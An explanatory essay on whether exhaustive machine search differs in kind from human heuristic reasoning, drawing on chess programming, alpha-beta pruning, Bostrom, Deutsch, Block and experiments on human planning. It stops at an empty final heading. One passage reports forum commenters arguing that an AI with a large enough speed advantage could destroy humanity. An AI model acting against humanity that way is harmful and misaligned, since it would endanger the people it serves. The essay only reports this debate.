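# Does exhaustive search give machines a qualitative advantage over human heuristic reasoning?

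## What do exhaustive search and heuristic search mean?

In computer science and the psychology of problem solving, search means looking for an answer among a set of possibilities. An exhaustive search covers the whole set, while a heuristic search uses rules of thumb to choose which part to cover. People play chess by heuristic search. A strong player thinks about a few of the legal moves and follows a few lines of play from each. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters analyse positions aloud, and in one experiment the master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives that figure and estimates that a machine examining every line of play for three moves by each side would have to consider about a billion positions.

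Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work. If such a machine could go through every possibility where people go through a few, its intelligence might differ from theirs in kind, or it might only be faster. The answer depends partly on what "going through every possibility" means. Even the standard exhaustive method in computer chess can skip nearly all the positions and still give the same answer as a program that visits every one.

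### Candidates and how to judge them

Every search has a candidate space, the set of all answers, moves or plans it could consider. A bicycle lock with four dials has a candidate space of 10,000 codes. A generator is a procedure that produces candidates from this space, such as counting from 0000 to 9999 for the lock. A checker or an evaluator then judges each candidate. A checker determines with certainty whether a candidate is correct, as the lock does by opening or staying shut. An evaluator estimates how good a candidate is, and can be wrong.

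A thief who tries every code from 0000 to 9999 is searching exhaustively and will open the lock by the ten-thousandth try. A thief who tries only birthdays, written as day and month, will open it within 366 tries if the owner chose a birthday. Otherwise, the thief learns only that the code is not a birthday. "Try birthdays" is a heuristic, a rule for choosing what to examine or when to stop that doesn't guarantee nothing better was skipped.

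Some games have a rule for evaluating any position with certainty. Shannon's example is Nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from piles. To apply the rule, a player writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is losing. A machine that uses this rule can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead.

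Nobody knows a simple rule of that kind for chess, and Shannon doubted that one existed. He instead proposed an evaluator that compares the two sides' scores. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each badly placed pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. He wrote that such principles are generalisations from many games, and that particular positions can probably contradict any of them.

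### The British Museum algorithm

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon named the simplest form of exhaustive search in the 1950s, while working on the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Their "British Museum algorithm" starts from the axioms and lists everything that follows from them in one step, then in two steps, and so on, checking each time whether the wanted theorem has appeared. The name refers to the idea that monkeys with typewriters would, given enough time, produce all the books in the British Museum.

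The British Museum algorithm requires no knowledge of logic beyond the rules of inference. People call exhaustive search "brute force" when it uses this little knowledge of the problem. If a proof exists, the algorithm will eventually find it. But the list of consequences grows so quickly with each step that Newell, Shaw and Simon treated the algorithm as something to improve on. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem and used heuristics, such as looking for known theorems of a similar form, so it could miss a proof that the British Museum algorithm would eventually have found.

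The British Museum algorithm will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it cannot establish that none exists. Proofs have no maximum length, so if the formula is not a theorem, the algorithm runs forever. The thief with 10,000 codes can try them all, and if every code fails, the thief knows that the lock is broken. This is a proof of absence, which establishes that no candidate in the space has a given property. It requires either searching the whole space or showing that the unsearched part cannot contain such a candidate.

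### Shannon's Type A and Type B

Chess has an end in this sense, because its drawing rules stop every game after a finite number of moves. In principle, a machine could follow every possible game to the end and work backwards to the perfect first move. Shannon showed that there are too many games to do this in practice. A practical program has to stop partway and apply an evaluator to the positions it has reached. Shannon distinguished two ways to do this.

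A Type A program examines every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and works back from them by a procedure called minimax. If high scores favour White and low scores favour Black, the program takes the lowest available score wherever Black is to move, since Black will choose it, and the highest wherever White is to move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. The program has to work out Black's best replies before choosing White's move, because Black replies after seeing what White has done.

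Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of game programmers learned to search all moves because a strong attack can begin with one that looks harmless. Shannon nonetheless expected a Type A program to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, searching three moves by each side takes the billion evaluations mentioned above. At a millionth of a second each, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for a move and 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would also play badly because it stops searching at the same depth whatever is happening on the board. If the last move it looks at is White's queen taking Black's queen, the program scores White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

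Shannon made the Type B program selective by giving it two extra rules. The first tests whether a position is quiet, and the program follows a line of play until it reaches a quiet position, going at least two moves deep and no more than about ten. The second scores each move on whether it is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks score high, defensive moves score in the middle, and most others score low. The deeper the program searches, the higher a move must score to be explored. Shannon warned that this screening must not throw out moves that merely look bad. Leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is often a very strong move, because taking it would be a mistake.

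Early programmers mostly favored Type B. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, that lasted until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient brute-force methods made Type A programs stronger.

However, a Type A program is exhaustive only down to its fixed depth, and it can choose a bad move because of what happens beyond that depth. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop. Black can put four pawns in the bishop's way, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them, which uses up eight turns. A search that stops there may score the position as if Black has lost four pawns but saved the queen, when in fact Black will lose the queen too. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

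### Alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's two types of search either examine every candidate, which takes more computation, or examine only some and risk missing the right answer. Sound pruning avoids that risk by skipping only candidates that the program has proved cannot change the answer. The main example in games is alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers arrived at in the 1950s and 1960s.

Take a very small tree, with scores that Plaat uses. White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each.

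| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

The program looks at A first. Black would answer with A1, so A is worth 3, and White can count on at least 3. The program then looks at B and finds that the reply B1 gives White only 2, so B is worth at most 2. If B2 leads to a score of 100, Black will play B1 instead, and if it leads to −50, B is even worse for White. White prefers A in either case, so the program can skip B2 without affecting its choice of move.

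In a larger tree, the program keeps track of two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score White is already sure of getting somewhere in the tree, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. Once alpha reaches or passes beta at a position, the remaining moves there cannot affect the final choice, so the program skips them. It still returns the same value as plain minimax.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B in the table above, it would have had to look at all four positions, both replies to B and then both replies to A, before arriving at the same 3. Alpha-beta saves nothing in the worst case, but in the best case, when the strongest move comes first at every turn, the saving is enormous and can be calculated.

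To prove a position's value, a program must show that White can get at least that much and no more. The first part requires one good move for White at each turn and every reply by Black, while the second requires every move by White and one good reply by Black. Marsland puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35. At a depth of eight, meaning four moves by each side, each part of the proof branches 35 ways at only four levels, so it involves 35⁴, or 1,500,625, final positions. The two parts share the line in which both sides play their best moves, so the total is 2 × 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249. Without pruning, the program would have to evaluate 35⁸ positions, about 2.25 trillion. Perfect ordering lets it ignore all but about one position in 750,000.

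Marsland credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof of the general formula. To establish the minimax value of a tree with W moves per position and a depth of D, any method must examine at least W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up to a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. Since the exponent is about half of D, a program with good move ordering can search roughly twice as deep for the same work.

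Perfect ordering would require the program to know the best moves before it searched for them, so real programs guess. They try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move, and they also try early any move that has refuted another line of play. Plaat reports that in typical high-performance programs the first move examined is the best one in more than 90 percent of positions. These are rules of thumb just as much as Shannon's screening rule, but a bad guess about order slows the search, while wrongly leaving out a move can lose the game.

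### Skipping moves that only look bad

Unsound pruning skips candidates that merely look unpromising. In chess programs it usually takes the form of "forward pruning", which drops a move after a quick estimate or a shallow search. The simplest version keeps only the few moves that look best at each position. Marsland called this sort of forward pruning "error prone and dangerous", though he allowed that sound versions exist and that the reduction in work makes the idea attractive. Some methods stop searching a line that is already good enough, on the assumption that the player to move can always improve the position a little. This assumption usually holds, but it fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse.

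The risk may still be worth taking. Björnsson and Marsland's *Multi-Cut αβ-Pruning in Game-Tree Search* describes a method for positions where the line being examined is expected to be refuted. The program first tries several moves at reduced depth. If enough of them seem to refute the line, the program abandons it without a full search. Any one of these shallow results may be wrong, but they are less likely to all be wrong, so an error is less likely to affect the choice of move. The program can use the time it saves to search deeper elsewhere. A deeper search with a few gaps may choose better moves than a shallower one without any, but only testing it in play can show whether it does. Deliberately skipping moves clearly helped in Go. Plaat recounts that Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that does this by sampling lines of play, worked much better there than minimax.

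### How much a search visits and what it can guarantee

The number of candidates a search visits is therefore a poor guide to what it has established. Compare two chess programs that look eight turns ahead in a position with 35 moves at every turn. One uses alpha-beta pruning with perfect ordering and evaluates about 3 million final positions. The other keeps the six moves that look best at each turn and evaluates all the positions they lead to, which is 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. Each program evaluates roughly a millionth of the 2.25 trillion final positions. The alpha-beta program still finds the minimax value of the whole tree, while the selective program finds only the value of the part it kept. If the best move was seventh on its list, the selective program discards it, and its results don't show the mistake.

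Making many attempts does not guarantee success either. A thief who sets the dials at random 10,000 times makes as many attempts as the one who counts from 0000 to 9999, but will repeat some codes and never reach others. The chance of missing the right one is about 37 percent.

A guarantee also covers only the space the program searched, and it depends on the procedure that judged the candidates. Björnsson and Marsland point out that the scores at the bottom of a chess tree are normally estimates, so alpha-beta finds the best move according to a given evaluator at a given depth, which may not be the best move in chess. The rules define checkmate, however, so a program that tests positions only for checkmate uses a checker instead of an evaluator. If the same eight-turn search then finds no way for White to force mate within four moves, that proves there is none. A master who has looked at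 44 positions without finding a mate may be just as sure, and will usually be right, but has not ruled one out.

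## What would make the advantage qualitative rather than merely large?

A chess program that evaluates 3 million positions where a master considers 44 has a large advantage. Whether that advantage is also qualitative depends on what the word means. It can mean that a machine solves problems people could never solve, can rule out having missed anything, finds what people systematically overlook, or reaches results people cannot understand. A machine could have any one of these advantages without the others, and each requires different evidence.

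### Four meanings of "qualitative"

Reach is the range of problems a searcher can solve. In the strict sense, a machine has greater reach than people if it can solve a problem that no person could solve even with unlimited time and tools. Exhaustive search alone can't provide that, because anyone able to follow the instructions for a search could get the same answer by hand, given enough time. Choosing a single move by going through Shannon's billion chess positions at one per second would take nearly 32 years without a break. A machine that solves in a day what people have failed to solve in a century therefore has greater reach in practice. To show that it has greater reach in the strict sense, someone would also have to explain why more time would not have helped people.

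A guarantee is knowledge that the search missed nothing. The evidence for it is either a finished exhaustive search that used a checker or a proof that others can verify. Guarantees distinguish exhaustive search from heuristic search, but they aren't unique to machines, because people can also get them by reasoning. For example, a person can see by counting that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2011 that the logic-solving programs of the time, given this problem as a long list of yes-or-no conditions, would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

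A blind spot is a region of the candidate space that a searcher's heuristics systematically lead it to skip. A hundred thieves who all try birthdays will get through the 366 codes faster than one thief would, but none of them will ever open a lock whose code is 4071. More people and more time don't help when everyone skips the same region. An exhaustive search has no blind spots within the space it covers. To show that a machine had escaped a human blind spot, it would have to find something that many capable people had looked for independently, with enough time, and missed because their methods steered them away from it. Otherwise, people might have missed it only because nobody had done the work. A machine that relies on heuristics can also share human blind spots. Shannon's list of moves worth exploring came from human chess, so a program that uses it may skip the moves that people skip.

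People may also be unable to understand what a machine has found. *The Science of Brute Force* describes a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof and welcomes such proofs, which it calls "beyond human understanding".

At 20 characters a second, a person would need more than 300,000 years to read the proof, so it is too long to follow, though its individual steps may be simple. Much shorter proofs can also be hard to understand. Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof* discusses a machine-found proof that fits on two pages of a 2002 book, in 4-point type. The theorem is true, but it is unclear whether people will ever have an accessible explanation of why.

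In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), the computer scientist Marijn Heule concludes that automated reasoning has to work completely differently from human reasoning, and he credits all his successes to that insight. But a program can follow a route that no person would and still reach an answer that anyone can understand. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises the more radical possibility that non-human systems might found new mathematics on "alien" lemmas (a lemma is an intermediate result used to prove others). Good evidence for that possibility would be a body of machine results that experts could verify and use but still couldn't explain after years of trying, though someone might explain them later.

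### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of exceeding human intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and it need not be faster or better at the things people can do. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

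Exhaustive search benefits most directly from speed and from additional searchers, who can divide a list of codes among themselves and hardly need to communicate. By one estimate in the guide, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, but the value of that speed depends on how a machine uses it. A chess master who thought ten million times faster, with the same habits, would still pass over the same kinds of moves. A machine could instead use the extra speed to examine every move, but with 35 moves at each turn and no pruning, it could look only four turns further ahead.

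Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it is itself good at, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first creating another kind of system. The three forms differ in direct reach, but each could eventually lead to the others, so their indirect reach is the same. The same reasoning may apply to people, in which case a problem they can solve only by building a machine is still within their indirect reach.

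### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other intelligence can. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he starts from the claim that the brain is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any computer program given enough time and memory. If so, a machine's hardware can exceed a brain's only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with the same technology.

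Deutsch then considers whether understanding some concepts might need a special kind of brain. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand something people can't, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain, such as one for mathematical insight, is still only a computer. It sends electrical signals and alters the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job for someone who lacked that part.

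Deutsch makes an exception to this argument for speed and memory. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He says many cases would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. Exhaustive search depends heavily on speed and memory, so even if Deutsch is right, a machine could in practice solve far more problems than people can. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that machines will find things people can never understand.

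Patel doubts that people can expand their memory and speed so easily. He also points out that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, unless they have brain damage, they could learn to, although they might first have to learn much of the culture in which such ideas make sense. His claim is hard to test because someone who never learns a subject may still have been able to learn it.

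A critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, objects to comparing people with Turing machines because a truly universal Turing machine needs infinite memory, which people don't have. Finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. The critic adds that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so built-in ways of thinking may constrain them forever. AIs are finite too, though their limits may be less restrictive. If the critic is right, extra memory could give a machine access to ideas an unaided person could never hold in mind. Deutsch would still propose giving the person more memory.

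### The LessWrong dispute over human stupidity

In a LessWrong post asking why people think humans are stupid, the user DragonGod similarly argued that minds become universal learners at some threshold between honeybees and humans, and that there are no further thresholds above it. On this view, no mind exceeds the human mind in the way that a Turing machine exceeds a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions. People can make up for their limited working memory with paper and computers. DragonGod also expected many useful kinds of thinking to require exponentially growing searches, which would limit the value of faster hardware.

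Some commenters questioned the threshold. One asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why someone ten points below it would not be one. Another asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee couldn't have made by comparing itself with an ant. Others said the distinction made no practical difference, because an AI with a large enough quantitative advantage could destroy humanity just as one with a qualitative advantage could. One compared this to a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord might be capable of learning the chemistry, but that wouldn't help him during the attack.

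DragonGod accepted that an AI able to follow many lines of thought at once might have a huge advantage, and might quickly solve problems that would take people centuries. DragonGod still considered this gap smaller than the one between chimpanzees and people, because people would eventually solve the same problems. The disagreement is partly about time, since DragonGod was asking what people could do without a deadline, while the commenters were thinking about conflicts in which the slower side loses. The commenters have the better argument about conflicts, but the kind of advantage still affects what people can do about it. A delay or a faster computer may help someone who is only too slow, but not someone who keeps looking in the wrong place.

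### A machine that looks up every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that could hold a conversation without thinking. The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers have listed every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

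The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He used the example to argue that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. If Block is right, a machine can cover every possible conversation and work completely differently from a person, yet still have no advantage over the people who filled in its answers.

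Block also considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. He assumed, admitting the figure was arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but with 50 sentences from the judge, that would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block replied that his argument only required the machine to be logically possible.

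Aaronson considers the size of such a table in connection with the Turing test. He assumes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them decided that the other was conscious. A table of all such exchanges would be finite, so the theory of what computers can compute in principle can't rule out a machine that passes the test. But the table would be far too large to fit inside the observable universe. Anyone who claims that machines can't pass the test therefore has to argue about the time and memory they would need. Other philosophers and computer scientists have replied to arguments of this kind that a program compact enough to exist would need something like abstract concepts and an ability to learn, which a giant table lacks. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but takes no position on whether the table would have a mind.

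Newell and Simon similarly connected intelligence with limited resources. In a passage Block quotes, they say the task of intelligence is to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion ...". Block asks whether "averting" means avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it. If postponing is enough, some version of his machine might count as intelligent. If a mind has to avoid it altogether, people might not count, because human thinking may also work only on problems that are short enough. This dilemma makes it hard to define intelligence as the opposite of exhaustive search. Still, the table would be so large that any real machine that converses well about whatever comes up must do something other than look up every conversation.

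### When both sides have computers

People can also use computers to run exhaustive searches. Someone who runs a search for checkmate on a laptop gets the same guarantee as an AI that runs the same program, so neither has an advantage. It would be arbitrary to let the person use pencil and paper but not the laptop. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about measuring the unaided human intellect.

Someone still has to choose the space to search, however, and even a complete search will miss a solution outside it. Suppose a thief builds a device that tries all 10,000 numerical codes, but the lock uses letters. The search will correctly rule out every numerical code, but the thief still won't be able to open the lock.

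An AI that chose its own searches could save a lot of time. Suppose each search takes one second, and a person needs ten minutes to study the result and set up the next one. A thousand searches would take about a week of continuous work. Making the searches a thousand times faster would save less than 17 minutes. If an AI instead did the person's part in one second per search, the whole series would take just over half an hour. This matters most when each result affects what to search next, because the person can't prepare all the searches in advance.

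The AI might also choose search spaces that people wouldn't think of. But it can't consider every possible question, so it needs heuristics to decide which ones to pursue, and those heuristics can have blind spots. If it learned them from people, it may have the same blind spots people do. When people and the AI have equally good search programs, the side with better heuristics for choosing what to search has the advantage.

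People could use this AI too, as Deutsch's argument suggests, but they would no longer be making the choices themselves. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. People who let an AI decide what to search would be in a similar position. They could benefit from its answers, and perhaps verify them, but they would be relying on its judgement about which questions were worth asking.

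## How do people search, and what do they miss?

A person who plans ahead searches much like Shannon's selective Type B program. Psychologists have mostly studied such planning with board games, puzzles and mazes, where researchers know all the options and can tell which ones a person passed over.

### Recognising patterns

De Groot found that the best chess players chose better moves than good club players but didn't look much further ahead. In 1973, Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase used de Groot's memory test, in which a master, a good amateur and a beginner saw a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory. The master put back far more pieces than the others when the position came from a real game, but did about as badly as the beginner when the pieces stood on random squares. Simon and Fernand Gobet later found that experts keep a small advantage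 even on random boards.

Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember chunks, which *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes as familiar groups of three or four pieces linked to typical moves. A master who sees a familiar chunk therefore thinks of the move that usually goes with it, without having to generate and reject the 30 or so other legal moves. But a master may never think of a good move if no familiar pattern suggests it.

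Researchers have argued ever since about whether experts also look further ahead. Chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from a player's moves how far ahead they were planning.

### How far ahead people look

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it all mentally.

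The researchers wrote a program that plays like a person. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, follows whichever line of play looks best so far, and drops moves with low scores. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might. They adjusted the program's settings to match each player's choices. For 40 people who played one another, it predicted 41 percent of moves, far more than chance. Thirty observers who watched parts of games could tell the program from people only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

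In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. The researchers attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, while the players' judgement of positions got slightly worse. About half of the improvement therefore came from noticing what was already on the board, which an ordinary game program does without practice. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning, attention and judgement all improved with practice, though their judgement had started lower than that of the players in the main experiment.

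Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned deeper but played no better. Judging by the fitted program, they overlooked more patterns at 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

The estimated search depth is four to six moves, more than players usually report. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that only the first few moves form a definite plan, and that their program often keeps searching after a person would have stopped. The estimate is also for people who have practised. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people search less deeply in games that are new to them.

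Experienced players were also better at recreating positions from memory, particularly the patterns that matter in the game. They may recognise those patterns faster and so have time to look further ahead, in which case recognition and search are parts of the same skill. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that the players came to search deeper, but describe the game as relatively simple. Chess and Go have many patterns that nobody would notice without long experience, so knowledge probably matters more in those games.

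### Stopping at a loss

The program that imitated people in this game discards unpromising moves. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested when people do the same. Its 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a known amount, and they aimed to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight. Eight moves allow 256 (2⁸) different sequences.

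The largest gain was 140. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group, and the largest gain could come right after it. Taking both would therefore earn a net 70 in the first group, 40 in the second and nothing in the third. A volunteer who stopped thinking about a sequence at the large loss would never consider the gain that followed.

People in all three groups tended to stop there. They did so just as much in the two groups where it cost them money as in the third, where it cost them nothing because some other sequence was always just as good. A model in which people considered every sequence to the end matched 77 percent of their choices. The best model, which included a stronger tendency to stop after large losses and an attraction to boxes that had paid well before, matched 91 percent. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains,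 but that didn't explain why they stopped.

Participants could accept a large loss when it came at the start of a short sequence. When the same loss came later in a longer sequence, they tended to avoid it and missed the gain that followed. Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian, meaning that it is a reflex that occurs whether or not it improves the outcome.

Unlike alpha-beta, this pruning can discard the best move, because a larger gain may follow the loss. For example, a chess player may give up a queen to force checkmate.

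### Planning on a simplified map

People can also reduce a search before it begins by leaving things out of the problem. A driver's map of a town omits the footpaths, so a driver planning a route with it doesn't have to consider them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people make a similar mental map for each task, with just enough detail to plan well.

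They define the value of such a map as the value of carrying out the plan it produces in the real world, minus the number of details it includes. Suppose that thinking about each obstacle in a maze takes as much effort as walking one step. An obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would add four steps to the walk, but an obstacle in a corner can be left out if nobody would pass through there.

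To test this, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes, which had seven obstacles each and were fully visible from the start. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to those that belonged in the best simplified map according to the theory. The pattern was the same when the obstacles became invisible before people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route first. In a further experiment, people saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that belonged in the best simplified map.

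Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification. Simplifying would save little effort if people first had to solve the whole maze to find out which obstacles mattered. A simplification can also be wrong. Someone who plans how to move a coffee table without thinking about the couch may back into the couch, even if they carefully consider every way of moving the table.

### A chess player who reasons from constraints

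*Reasoning is not search*, a LessWrong post about an online chess game, argues that human reasoning often involves very little search. The player was behind in material and short of time, and had to attack the white king before a white bishop could close the line to it. This required moving a rook out of another piece's way. All but three squares for the rook would have let White give check with the queen and then close the line. One of those three still let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop, so the player chose another, which sacrificed the rook.

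A few moves later, the player needed to uncover a check from the bishop while preventing the white queen from protecting the piece that would block it. Only one rook move did both, and it led to checkmate. The player describes this as finding constraints on the next move and then a move that satisfies them, with almost no searching through moves and replies.

A commenter objected that alpha-beta pruning also leaves very little to search if the program examines good moves first. The player, who had programmed alpha-beta, replied that people narrow the search using structure that is specific to a problem and may be new, and that this is why programs need orders of magnitude more search.

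The commenter is right that this is pruning. If a move must block the queen to work, a player can safely ignore every move that doesn't, and programs that solve problems by constraints do the same. But a programmer gives alpha-beta its rule in advance, whereas the player had to work out what a successful move in this position would have to do. The search was also incomplete. In the post, the player names three promising rook moves, explains what is wrong with one and plays another, but gives no reason for rejecting the third. The post is also one player's account of one win, and players can be badly mistaken about what they have considered.

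### A familiar mate hides a shorter one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. They could solve the first five with the same method. The next two also had a shorter solution, which over 80 percent of people missed. Only the shorter method worked on the puzzle after that, and 64 percent failed to solve it, compared with 5 percent of people who hadn't practised the longer method. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, for cases where a familiar idea keeps people from seeing a better one.

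Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in chess players. They showed players a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by a famous sequence called smothered mate, or in three moves by a less familiar one, and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw almost the same position, with one black bishop on a different square so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only the second position.

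| Players | Number | Found the shorter mate when both worked | Found it when only the shorter mate worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | – | 0% |

When a familiar mate was available, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, but there were only six, and the researchers estimate that an average grandmaster would have a 64 percent chance of finding it. The effect also appeared in other positions, where the researchers asked only for the best move.

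Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find it typically gave up after eight or nine seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* summarises a second study, in which the researchers tracked the eye movements of candidate masters. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one.

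The researchers suggest that many other biases work this way, including people's habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already believe, though they hadn't tested that. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) confirmed the effect on attention and also found a limit to it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. A familiar idea seems to do most harm when it works well enough that nothing prompts the player to drop it.

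A program that checked every line for a mate within three moves would find the shorter mate whether or not a longer one existed. If each position had 35 moves, the program would examine about 52.5 million final positions without pruning, or as few as 44,099 using alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering. It would have a clear advantage over the candidate masters, but the grandmasters also found the shorter mate, and so did the candidate masters once the familiar mate was removed.

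### Options people don't think of

People can also overlook a whole kind of solution. In experiments reported in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), by Adams, Converse and colleagues, people tended to add things even when removing something was simpler and better. In one task, they had to steady a Lego structure that rested on a single corner block. They could add blocks to support it, or remove the corner block so that the structure sat on the layer below. Other tasks included solving a geometrical puzzle and improving a miniature golf course. There were 1,153 participants in total, according to Nature Asia.

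Fillon and colleagues got the same result in a 2022 replication, according to FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in a database of replications. Participants came up with 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. Those numbers alone don't prove that people overlooked anything, because there may be more things to add than to remove.

The original experiments provide better evidence. People were more likely to find the subtractive solution if the task reminded them that they could remove things or gave them several chances to notice the problem with adding, and less likely if they had to do something else at the same time. This suggests that they often failed to think of removing anything, though some may have thought of it and rejected it. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive* notes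 that people get more recognition for additions and consider subtractions less creative, and that researchers are still investigating the causes. The tendency also varies, as the title of *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* indicates.

An exhaustive program would try removing every block, but only if its programmer had thought to allow removal.

People sometimes miss things they have looked at. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancer. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. They were checking for nodules, and a program that examined every point of the scan only for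 nodules could miss the gorilla too.

### When is it reasonable to skip options?

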